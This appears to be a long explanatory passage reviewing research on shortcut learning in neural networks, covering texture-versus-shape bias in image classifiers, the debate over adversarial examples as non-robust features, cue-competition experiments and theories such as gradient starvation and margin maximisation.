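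Their alternative is to remove one cue from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy is left. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories. To remove texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges. To disrupt global shape, the overall arrangement of an object, they cut each photograph into nine pieces and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with 36 pieces. Twenty people did the same task. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

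| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when the images' local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict experiment may have detected this reliance. The second ResNet-50, which has the same architecture but a more recent training recipe, did far better on the shuffled images. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may favour it, because modern recipes can alter the training images in ways that resemble the tests.

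The result is strong evidence against the claim that these networks use little but texture. It is weaker evidence that they rely more on shape, because the tests disrupted shape more severely than texture. On the paper's own measures, where an untouched photograph scores 1, the smoothing filter left a texture score of 0.52, while shuffling 36 pieces left a shape score of 0.18. The 16 categories are also easy to tell apart, and most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the networks kept an average of 62% of their accuracy when texture was removed and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Disrupting shape reduced accuracy more in 88% of the categories, but the networks still depend on texture, since they lost more than a third of their accuracy without it.

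### Tests from 2026

Geirhos and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply, but Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) take up the question in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They object that a drop in accuracy reflects both how much a network relies on a cue and how much useful information the treatment destroyed. To separate the two, they describe each image by a fixed set of simple measurements that involve no neural network. They calculate J, the spread of these measurements between categories divided by their spread within categories. The damage done by a treatment is 1 − J(treated)/J(original), so if J falls from 4 to 1, the damage is 0.75.

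Researchers blurred images to remove texture and warped them to disrupt shape, at many strengths. Where the two treatments did about equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring. On this evidence, the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

This doesn't settle the matter either, because the choice of treatments may explain as much of the reversal as the matching does. Blurring weakens edges too, which is why Burgert and colleagues preferred their filter. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled pieces with a gentler warping. Even before they matched the damage, blurring hurt four of the five networks more than warping did in a comparison at a single setting.

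Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people have trouble with the cue-conflict images too. They asked 88 people to name the category of a shape or a texture. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.29 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes. They also made 6,000 clearer images from 20 categories, half of which people recognise mainly by shape and half mainly by texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture, where 0.5 means no preference, was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones.

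The new images, however, appear to show one cue at a time, so the score measures how well a network can use each cue when the other is absent. A network could use both equally well and still classify by texture when they conflict. *The Shape of Events* (2026) similarly treats a network's preference between conflicting cues and its reliance on each cue in ordinary images as separate properties that need separate tests.

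A rise in the shape share can also mislead, because a network can produce one by getting worse at using texture without getting any better at using shape. To avoid this problem, Doshi and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged one way to show, for example, a wolf and another way to show an elephant. A model scores only if it classifies both pictures correctly, and guessing among the nine possible animals would succeed about 1% of the time. ResNet-50 scored 17% and the BagNets between 1% and 6%. Retraining on stylised images greatly increased the shape share but made little or no difference to this score.

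So the rise from 22% to 81% may mostly reflect reduced reliance on texture. That can't explain all of it, because the retrained ResNet-50 scored 79.0% on stylised photographs while the best BagNet scored 48.9%, and the difference must come from structures larger than 33 pixels. But those structures may still be fragments of objects rather than whole objects.

### Newer models

Many newer models rely less on texture by most of these measures. The vision transformer's architecture alone seems to make little difference, although it lets each patch of an image draw on information from all the others, which might be expected to help with global shape. Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with a local form of this mechanism, and the shape share hardly changed (20.2%, against 23.2%). In the table above, the ordinary vision transformer is close to the ResNet-50 with modern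 training.

Scale and training method appear to matter more. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, and three of DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels. All six preferred shape on the new images. On the old images, all three DINOv2 models clearly preferred shape, but only one OpenCLIP model did. Researchers have also reported a strong preference for shape in generative classifiers, which are image generators adapted to choose between categories.

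The test with rearranged pieces shows the largest differences. Two vision transformers of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, with 76% for one trained on labels and 75% for SigLIP, which learned from captions. On the rearranged pieces, the label-trained model scored 24% and SigLIP scored 78%. Someone inferring what these models rely on from their ImageNet accuracy alone would reach the same conclusion about both.

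Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct a model towards high-level concepts. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) fits this, reporting that language guidance shifted models towards shape on a small version of ImageNet. But captions can't be necessary, because a DINOv2 model trained without them scored 61% on the rearranged pieces. These models also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the training objective.

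### If the effect was misdescribed

If Burgert and colleagues are right that the standard ResNet-50 relied mostly on local shape, then the suggestion that networks learn texture because texture is sufficient explained something that had not happened. The reasoning would not have revealed the mistake, because the argument is just as plausible with "local shape" in place of "texture". The BagNets would still be evidence for it, since a square of 33 pixels can contain the outline of an ear as well as fur. The older shape hypothesis is compatible with the bare selection claim too, because recognising wheels and windows also lowers the loss.

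The disagreement is partly about words. Geirhos and colleagues define texture by statistics that stay the same across a region, and allow that a texture may contain small shapes, as a mass of bottles does. Much of what they call texture is therefore what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Both groups could accept that the standard ResNet-50 depended heavily on small-scale structure and much less on how an object's parts are arranged. The BagNets gave a reason to expect this that did not depend on which cues ordinary networks had learned. But they gave reason to think only that such a network was possible, and Hermann and colleagues' experiment with letters shows that networks do not always favour the smaller pattern.

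The dispute casts less doubt on the predictions about changing the data. Larger crops raised the shape share whether the networks had been using fur or the outlines of ears. Sawada and colleagues still describe the preference for texture as inherent to convolutional architecture, but it has varied widely among networks with the same architecture and different training images.

Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of image. It depended more on texture in satellite and aerial photographs than in everyday photographs, and it often depended on colour in medical images. They point out that fields and residential areas have distinctive textures but no typical outline, and that colour matters for diagnosis in skin and tissue samples. They offered these reasons after seeing the results, but someone who knows a new kind of image well could use similar reasoning to predict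 what a network would depend on before training it.

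## Image classifiers trained on labels that look wrong to people

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers rely on patterns people cannot see, as well as visible cues such as texture and the outline of an ear. They reasoned that engineers train a classifier only to be accurate, so it will tend to use "any available signal", and training does not favour a tail or a pair of ears over equally predictive patterns. They concluded that a network could learn to recognise ordinary photographs from a training set whose labels look wrong to people.

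### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Several research groups discovered such examples independently in 2013. The attacker uses the same calculus as gradient descent, but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image of, say, a dog to lower the loss for the label "cat". If the total change exceeds a set limit, the attacker scales it back and continues. After perhaps 100 small steps, the network classifies the image as a cat, while people still see the same dog.

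Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. They limited how much a photograph could be changed, so that a change spread evenly over the picture would move each number by only about 0.009.

Adversarial examples, pictures altered to fool one network, often fool others too, even networks with a different architecture. Most explanations at the time treated these examples as defects. Some researchers blamed overfitting to the training photographs, and others the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions, where any boundary between categories may pass close to most pictures.

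### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The label y is again +1 for one category and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ from a permitted set Δ:

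E[min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ greater than 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when γ is 0. In an invented example, cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1. A feature measuring ear shape has an average y·f(x) of 0.8, and no permitted change can lower it by more than 0.1, so it is robust. A faint pattern of pixels has an average of 0.5, but a permitted change can lower it to −1.5, so that it indicates the wrong animal.

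The simplest loss in the paper is minus the average of y times a weighted sum of features. A feature affects this loss only through E[y·f(x)], so it makes no difference whether people can see the feature or an adversary can reverse it. This is close to the bare selection claim written in symbols. Adversarial training replaces the loss with the worst loss an adversary can cause, which penalises reliance on non-robust features.

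### Dogs labelled as cats

The hypothesis was that ordinary photographs contain useful but non-robust features, that trained networks use them, and that attacks work by altering them. To test it, the researchers trained a network on ordinary photographs, altered each training picture until the network assigned it to a target category, and relabelled the picture with that category. For example, they labelled a dog altered towards "cat" as a cat, although it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new network on only the relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

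In one version they chose each target label at random, so a dog was equally likely to get any label. In the other they moved every category to the next one on the list, so all dogs were labelled "frog" and all cats were labelled "deer". They ran both versions on ImageNet photographs too, sorted into nine broad groups of animals.

| Training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet animals |
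|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, systematic labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the attack had merely exploited a quirk of the first network, the altered dogs would have contained no information about real cats. The new network would have learned nothing from the random labels and scored about 10%, the same as guessing on CIFAR-10. With the systematic labels it would have scored worse than guessing, because it would have learned from the dogs visible in the images to label dogs "frogs".

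In a control experiment, the researchers altered the pictures using an adversarially trained network, whose answers are hard to change. A new network trained on these pictures with systematically shifted labels mostly learned those labels, for example calling dogs "frogs". It scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, compared with 43.7% and 16.2% in the main experiment.

### Objections and replies in 2019

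The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both replicated the relabelling result with their own code, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the random version. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack that pushes a dog image towards "cat" might raise the feature to −0.9, and the image would still plainly show a dog. But because the labels are otherwise random, even this small rise correlates the feature with the new label, and a network can learn from that. A linear classifier that used only robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random version, so visible features explain some of that result. After training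 on the systematic version, it scored 6.8%, below chance. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had designed the systematic version partly because of this weakness.

The systematic version also answers a concern about the definitions. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that a feature can count as useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. If the network relied on such mixtures, an attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the systematic labels would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong category. It would then do badly on ordinary photographs, but the network in the experiment did not.

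Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong label, such as the mistakes an earlier network made on its training pictures. This suggests that the altered pictures pass on what the first network had learned. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description but replied that it supports their hypothesis. If the attack had altered only features that predict nothing about real photographs, the second network would have learned nothing useful from them. Wallace's results still make it less surprising that a network can learn from labels that look wrong.

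Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised the most important objection by constructing adversarial examples that do not carry such features. At each step he changed the picture to fool one network while ensuring that ten others, trained from different random starting points, still classified it correctly. The altered pictures fooled the target network about 99% of the time but almost never a newly trained one. He then repeated the systematic relabelling with standard attacks and with his own, once with a limit on the change to each colour value and once with a limit on the total change.

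| Attack | Fools a newly trained network | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per value | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per value | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, total limit | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total limit | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the retrained network behaved as the defect view implies. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do and that fixing defects will therefore not remove the problem. This concession was already in a footnote to the original paper, so the result counts against the paper's title more than its argument.

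Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous". For every robust feature, one can define another function that gives the same values on real pictures but different values on altered ones, so every dataset has non-robust features under that definition. The criticism is fair, but the relabelling experiment doesn't depend on the definition, because a network still had to learn something from the altered pictures that worked on real ones.

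### How the result has held up

The basic result is secure. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with systematic ones. With Nakkiran's attack, these fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. They also estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is by checking whether an alteration made for one network changed the outputs of four others trained in the same way. About 64% of successful alterations had little effect on the other four when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1/255, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8/255. The weakest successful attacks therefore often exploit defects in a single network, while stronger ones mostly exploit something the networks share.

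A companion experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues found that such a network kept 42.2% accuracy against a weak attack but only 2.0% against a stronger one. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% against the stronger attack. They concluded that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, so removing these features from a dataset is harder than it first seemed.

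The relabelling result may come from geometry rather than from patterns in the photographs that the networks share. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose this explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In their model, all natural images lie on a thin sheet within the space of possible inputs. The network's boundary between two categories runs close to the sheet, just below the cats and just above the dogs. An attack pushes the cats down through the boundary and the dogs up through it. When a new network learns to call the lowered cats "dog" and the raised dogs "cat", it has to put its boundary between the old and new positions, roughly where the first network had it. The original cats are above that boundary, so the new network classifies them correctly.

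Shamir and colleagues devised this account after the result was known. It does not depend on a faint cat pattern, though they say it does not necessarily contradict the original explanation. Another explanation, from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), is that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Researchers have not settled the underlying cause. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) leaves open whether adversarial examples come mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to networks packing many features into a limited number of units.

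Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute how useful the invisible features are. They trained networks without labels on pictures made to contain mainly non-robust features, for example by having the networks fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, and divided the result by what the same method achieves with ordinary photographs. Under the least successful method, the ratio was 0.31, against 0.79 for pictures with robust features. Attacks transferred well between networks with different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

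Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, not "real" features. This is a good reason not to treat these features as general knowledge about cats and dogs. But it doesn't count against selection reasoning, which gives no reason to expect that a pattern that predicts labels will also help a network fill in missing patches.

The experiment also works outside everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated it on five collections of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. The new networks scored 59.2% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The study used only random labels, so Goh's objection applies and visible features may account for part of these scores.

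Mouton and colleagues also tried adversarial training. On the tissue images, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 88.6% to 76.1% but raised accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded ones from 24.9% to 45.8%. Relying on non-robust features therefore has the main property of a shortcut, helping on ordinary images and hurting on degraded ones, even when nobody attacks the network.

Cues that people can't see may also cause errors on some ordinary photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Jammers* that a standard ResNet-50 was wrong and an adversarially trained one right on 4.3% of ImageNet's validation images, while the reverse was true of 10.0%. After blurring removed fine detail, the standard network correctly classified up to 31.8% of the images that only the adversarially trained one had got right. Some of that improvement is probably chance, because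 the standard network had got all of those images wrong, so any change could only raise its accuracy.

### What the experiment was derived from

Ilyas and colleagues wrote that their framework let them "predict the outcome" of their experiments. They published the framework and the results together, so outsiders cannot check whether the prediction came first. The framework implied only that accuracy would be well above chance, not that it would be 43.7%. That was still a risky prediction, because the defect view implied accuracy at or below chance, and informed researchers doubted the result until they had reproduced it.

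The bare selection claim does not imply even that much, because it leaves open whether photographs contain invisible patterns that predict the label and whether attacks alter them. It is also compatible with the defect view, because keeping what lowers the loss can produce a defect, as it did when Nakkiran trained a network to distinguish black squares from white ones with 10% of the training labels wrong. The network was robust after one pass through the data. Further training lowered the loss by fitting the wrong labels, and then a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip almost any answer.

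The experiment therefore tested a narrower hypothesis about photographs and attacks, which had separate grounds in earlier work. Members of the same team had studied a simplified problem with robust and non-robust features. In 2018 Jetley and colleagues had found patterns that mean nothing to people but can fool a network and are also essential to its ordinary accuracy. Reasoning about selection added the expectation that networks would use such patterns if they existed. This was useful because someone who assumed that networks rely on the same features as people would have had little reason to try the experiment.

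The result gives less support to the easy-cue claim. In the systematic version, both the visible dog and the invisible alteration indicate the label "frog", so a network can lower its loss by using either. In the original experiment, the new network mostly followed the invisible cue, but when Nakkiran used a standard attack with a limit on the change to each colour value, it mostly followed the visible one. Nobody had measured beforehand which cue was easier to learn. *Feature Purification* (2020) derives from the training dynamics of certain simple networks why ordinary training leads to adversarial examples, but it appeared a year after the relabelling experiment.

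## Experiments in which two cues compete

In some of these experiments, unlike the relabelling experiments, researchers build the cues themselves, so they know how reliable each cue is and can often rank the cues by difficulty before training starts. If anyone can predict which cue a network will use, they should be able to do so here.

### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues joined handwritten digits to small colour photographs in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Every image in one category combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. A network could use the digit, the vehicle or both to classify an image. The vehicles were not especially hard to tell apart, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

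The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then replaced either the digits or the vehicles with random ones. Replacing the vehicles did not change the networks' answers or their confidence, but replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a version of this experiment with ten digits and ten kinds of object. When digits and objects were paired at random, the network's answers matched the digit about 99% of the time.

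Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of simplicity, not just the intuition that digits are easier than vehicles. They call one cue simpler than another if it needs a boundary with fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as the cue allows. Suppose the cue is a single number. If all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, one cut separates them. If the two categories alternate in five bands along the line, separating them takes four cuts.

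Researchers trained networks on inputs made up of 50 numbers, each of which predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold separated the classes on one of the numbers, while on the other 49 the classes alternated across five bands of values. Networks of three architectures relied entirely on the single-threshold number. When the researchers removed it, the networks learned to use the banded numbers and scored 100%, so they were large enough to learn them.

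In a harder test, the single-cut cue could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other cues, now with seven bands, could still give 100%. The networks again used only the single-cut cue and scored about 94% to 95% on new data. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions to that cue.

The bare selection claim gives no reason to expect this result, because a perfect cue was available and the networks could learn it. The easy-cue claim does give a reason, and the researchers had built a measure of ease into the data. Shah and colleagues call the preference for easy cues simplicity bias. They hypothesise that the shortcuts in real datasets are simple in the same sense, but this is much harder to test because nobody knows how to count the straight pieces needed to recognise a hospital from an X-ray. Morwani, Batra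 and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because they lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature.

### What one can read off an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how easily different properties of an image can be recovered after untrained networks have transformed it. They showed the networks pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained a linear classifier to identify each property from the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture.

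They then trained the networks on pictures in which two of these properties predicted the label perfectly. When the properties were colour and shape, the trained networks represented colour much more clearly. When they were shape and texture, the networks favoured shape. Both results matched the order in the untrained networks. The losing property sometimes became harder to recover than it had been before training, even though it also predicted the label perfectly.

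Texture ranked last among the cues in these pictures, whereas many researchers think that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. The measure's ranking of cues therefore applies only to the dataset being measured.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether ease can outweigh reliability, using strings of 32 bits. A single layer could extract the easy cue from the first half of the string. The hard cue, in the second half, depended on whether certain bits differed, which a single layer cannot compute. The hard cue was right 90% of the time, and they varied the reliability of the easy one. The network preferred the easy cue even when that cue was right only 80% of the time. This preference also matched what they could recover from an untrained network.

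### Equally reliable cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues compared four cues at once. They trained networks on pictures of simple figures in three categories, each with its own colour, size, shape and orientation, so each cue alone predicted the category perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures that combined, for example, the colour of one category with the shape of another. Three quite different architectures all followed colour, and the result hardly varied over ten random starting points. One architecture also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order.

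To explain the order, the researchers estimated how complex each cue is. In theory, a cue's complexity is the length of the shortest description of a function that computes it. That length can't be calculated, so they looked for the smallest network of one type that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. This network had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. A network with 273,000 parameters could not learn orientation to this standard.

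This order matches the networks' preferences. The match is modest evidence, since four cues have only 24 possible orders and the researchers present the estimates as an explanation of a preference they had already observed. They made no such estimates for their other dataset, photographs of faces, where the networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age. None of those three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled, which a forecaster could not have ranked.

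Scimeca and colleagues suggest that networks prefer simple cues because far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. To support this, they started training near solutions that relied on a cue other than colour. When they started far enough from those solutions, training led to a solution that relied on colour. By this test, solutions based on shape were more stable than those based on size, although the networks had preferred size to shape.

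### A single pixel

The most extreme of these experiments comes from research on protecting data from unwanted use. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training photograph, using the same position and colour for all the photographs in a category. They searched 8,192 combinations of position and colour for each category and chose the one that differed most, and most consistently, from the original photographs.

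A standard network trained on the altered photographs classified 15.6% of ordinary ones correctly, compared with 94.0% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Five other architectures scored between 11% and 22%. The objects were still recognisable in the altered photographs, since a network trained on the originals classified 99.5% of them correctly. When the researchers moved the altered pixels onto other photographs, the network trained on the altered photographs chose the class associated with the pixel 72% of the time.

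Wu and colleagues reasoned that networks ignore the content of an image if an easier cue is sufficient, and they designed the pixel to be such a cue. They had good reason to expect it to do some harm, because earlier methods that altered the whole image had worked. But they call it surprising that a single pixel could affect the networks so severely, so their reasoning predicted the direction of the effect much better than its size.

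### How much reliability ease can replace

The easy-cue claim needs to specify how much easier a cue must be to make up for being less reliable. Hermann and colleagues came closest to specifying this in their 2023 study of predictivity (reliability) and availability (ease). The intended cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut less often, but the researchers amplified the shortcut by a chosen factor. They then compared the network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier, since even that classifier may make some use of an imperfect cue.

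The bias towards the amplified cue was stronger in deeper networks. In a version with pictures, the two cues were the colours of a circle and a square, and the researchers varied the sizes of the shapes. A standard image network favoured the colour of the larger shape even when it was less reliable.

They also derived a formula for which cue should win in a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network should be more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ is the distance from the average example in a category to the boundary, in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the less reliable cue should win once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other.

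The formula depends on several approximations, including that examples within a category vary little, and it predicts which cue wins but not by how much. It also applies only to cues that differ in scale. Area can't be the only factor that matters, because a single pixel won against a truck despite being much smaller.

### Predicting what a language model will need

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested a way to predict how readily a language model would abandon a shortcut. They hypothesised that a model needs fewer counterexamples if the intended cue is easy to extract from what the model has already learned. Two of the researchers, Pavlick and Linzen, had worked on HANS, the test of reliance on shared words.

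The researchers measured a cue's extractability by its description length, which is the number of bits a sender needs to tell a receiver which sentences contain the cue. Both have the sentences and the same model, which learns from each answer as it arrives, so the sender needs to send only what the model fails to predict. A cue that the model learns quickly takes few bits. The researchers divided the shortcut's description length by the intended cue's, so a high ratio means that the intended cue is relatively easy to extract.

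The first experiment used a small network and sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of a 2, which took about 400 bits. When the intended cue was the presence of a 1, which took 290 bits, the network ignored the shortcut after seeing counterexamples in 0.1% of its training data. When the intended cue was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took almost 398,000 bits, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training data contradicted the shortcut.

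They then fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of cues. In one pair, the intended cue was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they increased the share of counterexamples until the model performed almost perfectly.

The easier the intended cue was by their measure, the fewer counterexamples the models needed to use it. The rank correlation between ease and counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for Google's T5 and −0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-2. A correlation of −1 would mean the two orders were exactly reversed. When the intended cue was easier than the shortcut, T5 used it even without counterexamples.

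This is good evidence for the easy-cue claim, because the measure came from separate training runs in which the two cues did not compete. It is only a correlation, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a cue. They suggest testing this by making a cue more extractable before fine-tuning. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2021) also found that description length was a sensitive measure of inductive bias in models that convert one sequence into another.

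### A linear example

None of these measures explains why training would favour an easy cue over a perfect one. The dynamics accounts offer a possible explanation, which a small example can illustrate.

Suppose there are 100 training photographs of cows and camels, and the background agrees with the label in 95 of them. A linear classifier receives 102 numbers for each photograph. Shape is +0.1 for a cow and −0.1 for a camel. Background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Each of the other 100 numbers corresponds to a different photograph, and is 1 for that photograph and 0 for the rest. These numbers represent details found in only one photograph, which the classifier can use to memorise it.

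The classifier has to give every photograph a margin of at least 1, and the table compares three ways of doing so. The overall size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The weights for single photographs are positive for cows and negative for camels.

| Rule | Shape weight | Background weight | Weights for single photographs | Overall size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
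| Background, plus memorised exceptions | 0 | 1 | 2 for each of the 5 exceptions | 4.6 |
| Smallest possible weights | 1.65 | 0.74 | 1.58 for each exception, 0.09 for each other photograph | 4.1 |

Shape alone classifies all the photographs correctly, but it needs a weight of 10 because its values are small. Using the background for 95 photographs and memorising the other five requires weights less than half as large overall. The solution with the smallest weights mixes all three kinds of input but relies mainly on the background. A new cow on grass gets a margin of 0.17 from shape and 0.74 from the background. A new cow on sand gets 0.17 − 0.74 = −0.58 (after rounding), so the classifier labels it a camel.

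The prediction comes from the tendency of gradient descent on log-loss to maximise the margin, which moves the classifier towards the solution in the last row. The selection claim alone does not predict this, because all three rules classify every training photograph correctly, and scaling up the weights of any of them brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

The result also depends on details that a verbal argument would leave out. If shape were ±1 instead of ±0.1, the background weight in the smallest solution would fall to 0.04, and the classifier would recognise a cow on sand. Without the 100 numbers for single photographs, the classifier could not memorise the exceptions. Any weight on the background would then reduce the margins on those exceptions, so the smallest solution would use only shape. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that this is why the simplest textbook version of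 the problem, with only two inputs, does not reproduce the shortcut.

### Starvation, margins and kernels

One of three accounts of what happens in such cases concerns the order in which a network learns its cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed this into a general theory.

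Under log-loss, an example with margin m contributes a gradient proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. In the linear example, the first update changes the background weight nine times as much as the shape weight. If the background alone gives a photograph a margin of 5, the photograph's gradient on the shape weight falls to about one seventy-fifth of its original size, so it does little to make the network learn shape.

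Pezeshki and colleagues define a feature's strength from the network's equations at the start of training. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens when two features interact and one is stronger, in networks wide enough that the output is roughly a linear function of the parameters.

In one demonstration, two groups of points curved around each other, and a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary and ignored one coordinate. Longer training and a different architecture made no difference, but with a penalty on large outputs, the network learned a curved boundary again. According to the equations, this penalty stops the features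 from interfering with each other.

The large-margin account, from Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues, concerns the solution that training reaches, not the order of learning. For linear classifiers, the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

This can't be the whole explanation for nonlinear networks. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks learned a boundary that used only the simplest cue, even though one that used all 50 cues would have been much further from the examples. Gradient starvation fits this result better, because the simplest cue could reduce the loss before the others had much effect.

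*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* tests whether the preference disappears if training stops rewarding large margins. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table of how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel splits into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue, and the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. In a linear network trained on clustered data, the patterns for the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, the network therefore learns the background patterns first.

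Larger clusters also keep more influence after training, because examples within a cluster vary. Suppose two cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin. For training with squared error, the paper derives a weight of π/(v + π) for the direction of each cluster, where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the variance within clusters. If the shares are 0.475 and 0.025 and v is 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05. If v is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71. If v is 0, both weights are 1, whatever the shares.

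Squared error penalises an output for being too large as well as too small, so it does not reward ever larger margins. The paper proves that a linear network trained on log-loss plus a penalty on large outputs approaches the squared-error solution as the penalty grows stronger. That solution can still rely on the shortcut. In the linear example above, squared-error training that starts from zero ends with exactly the weights in the last row of the table, including the large weight on the background.

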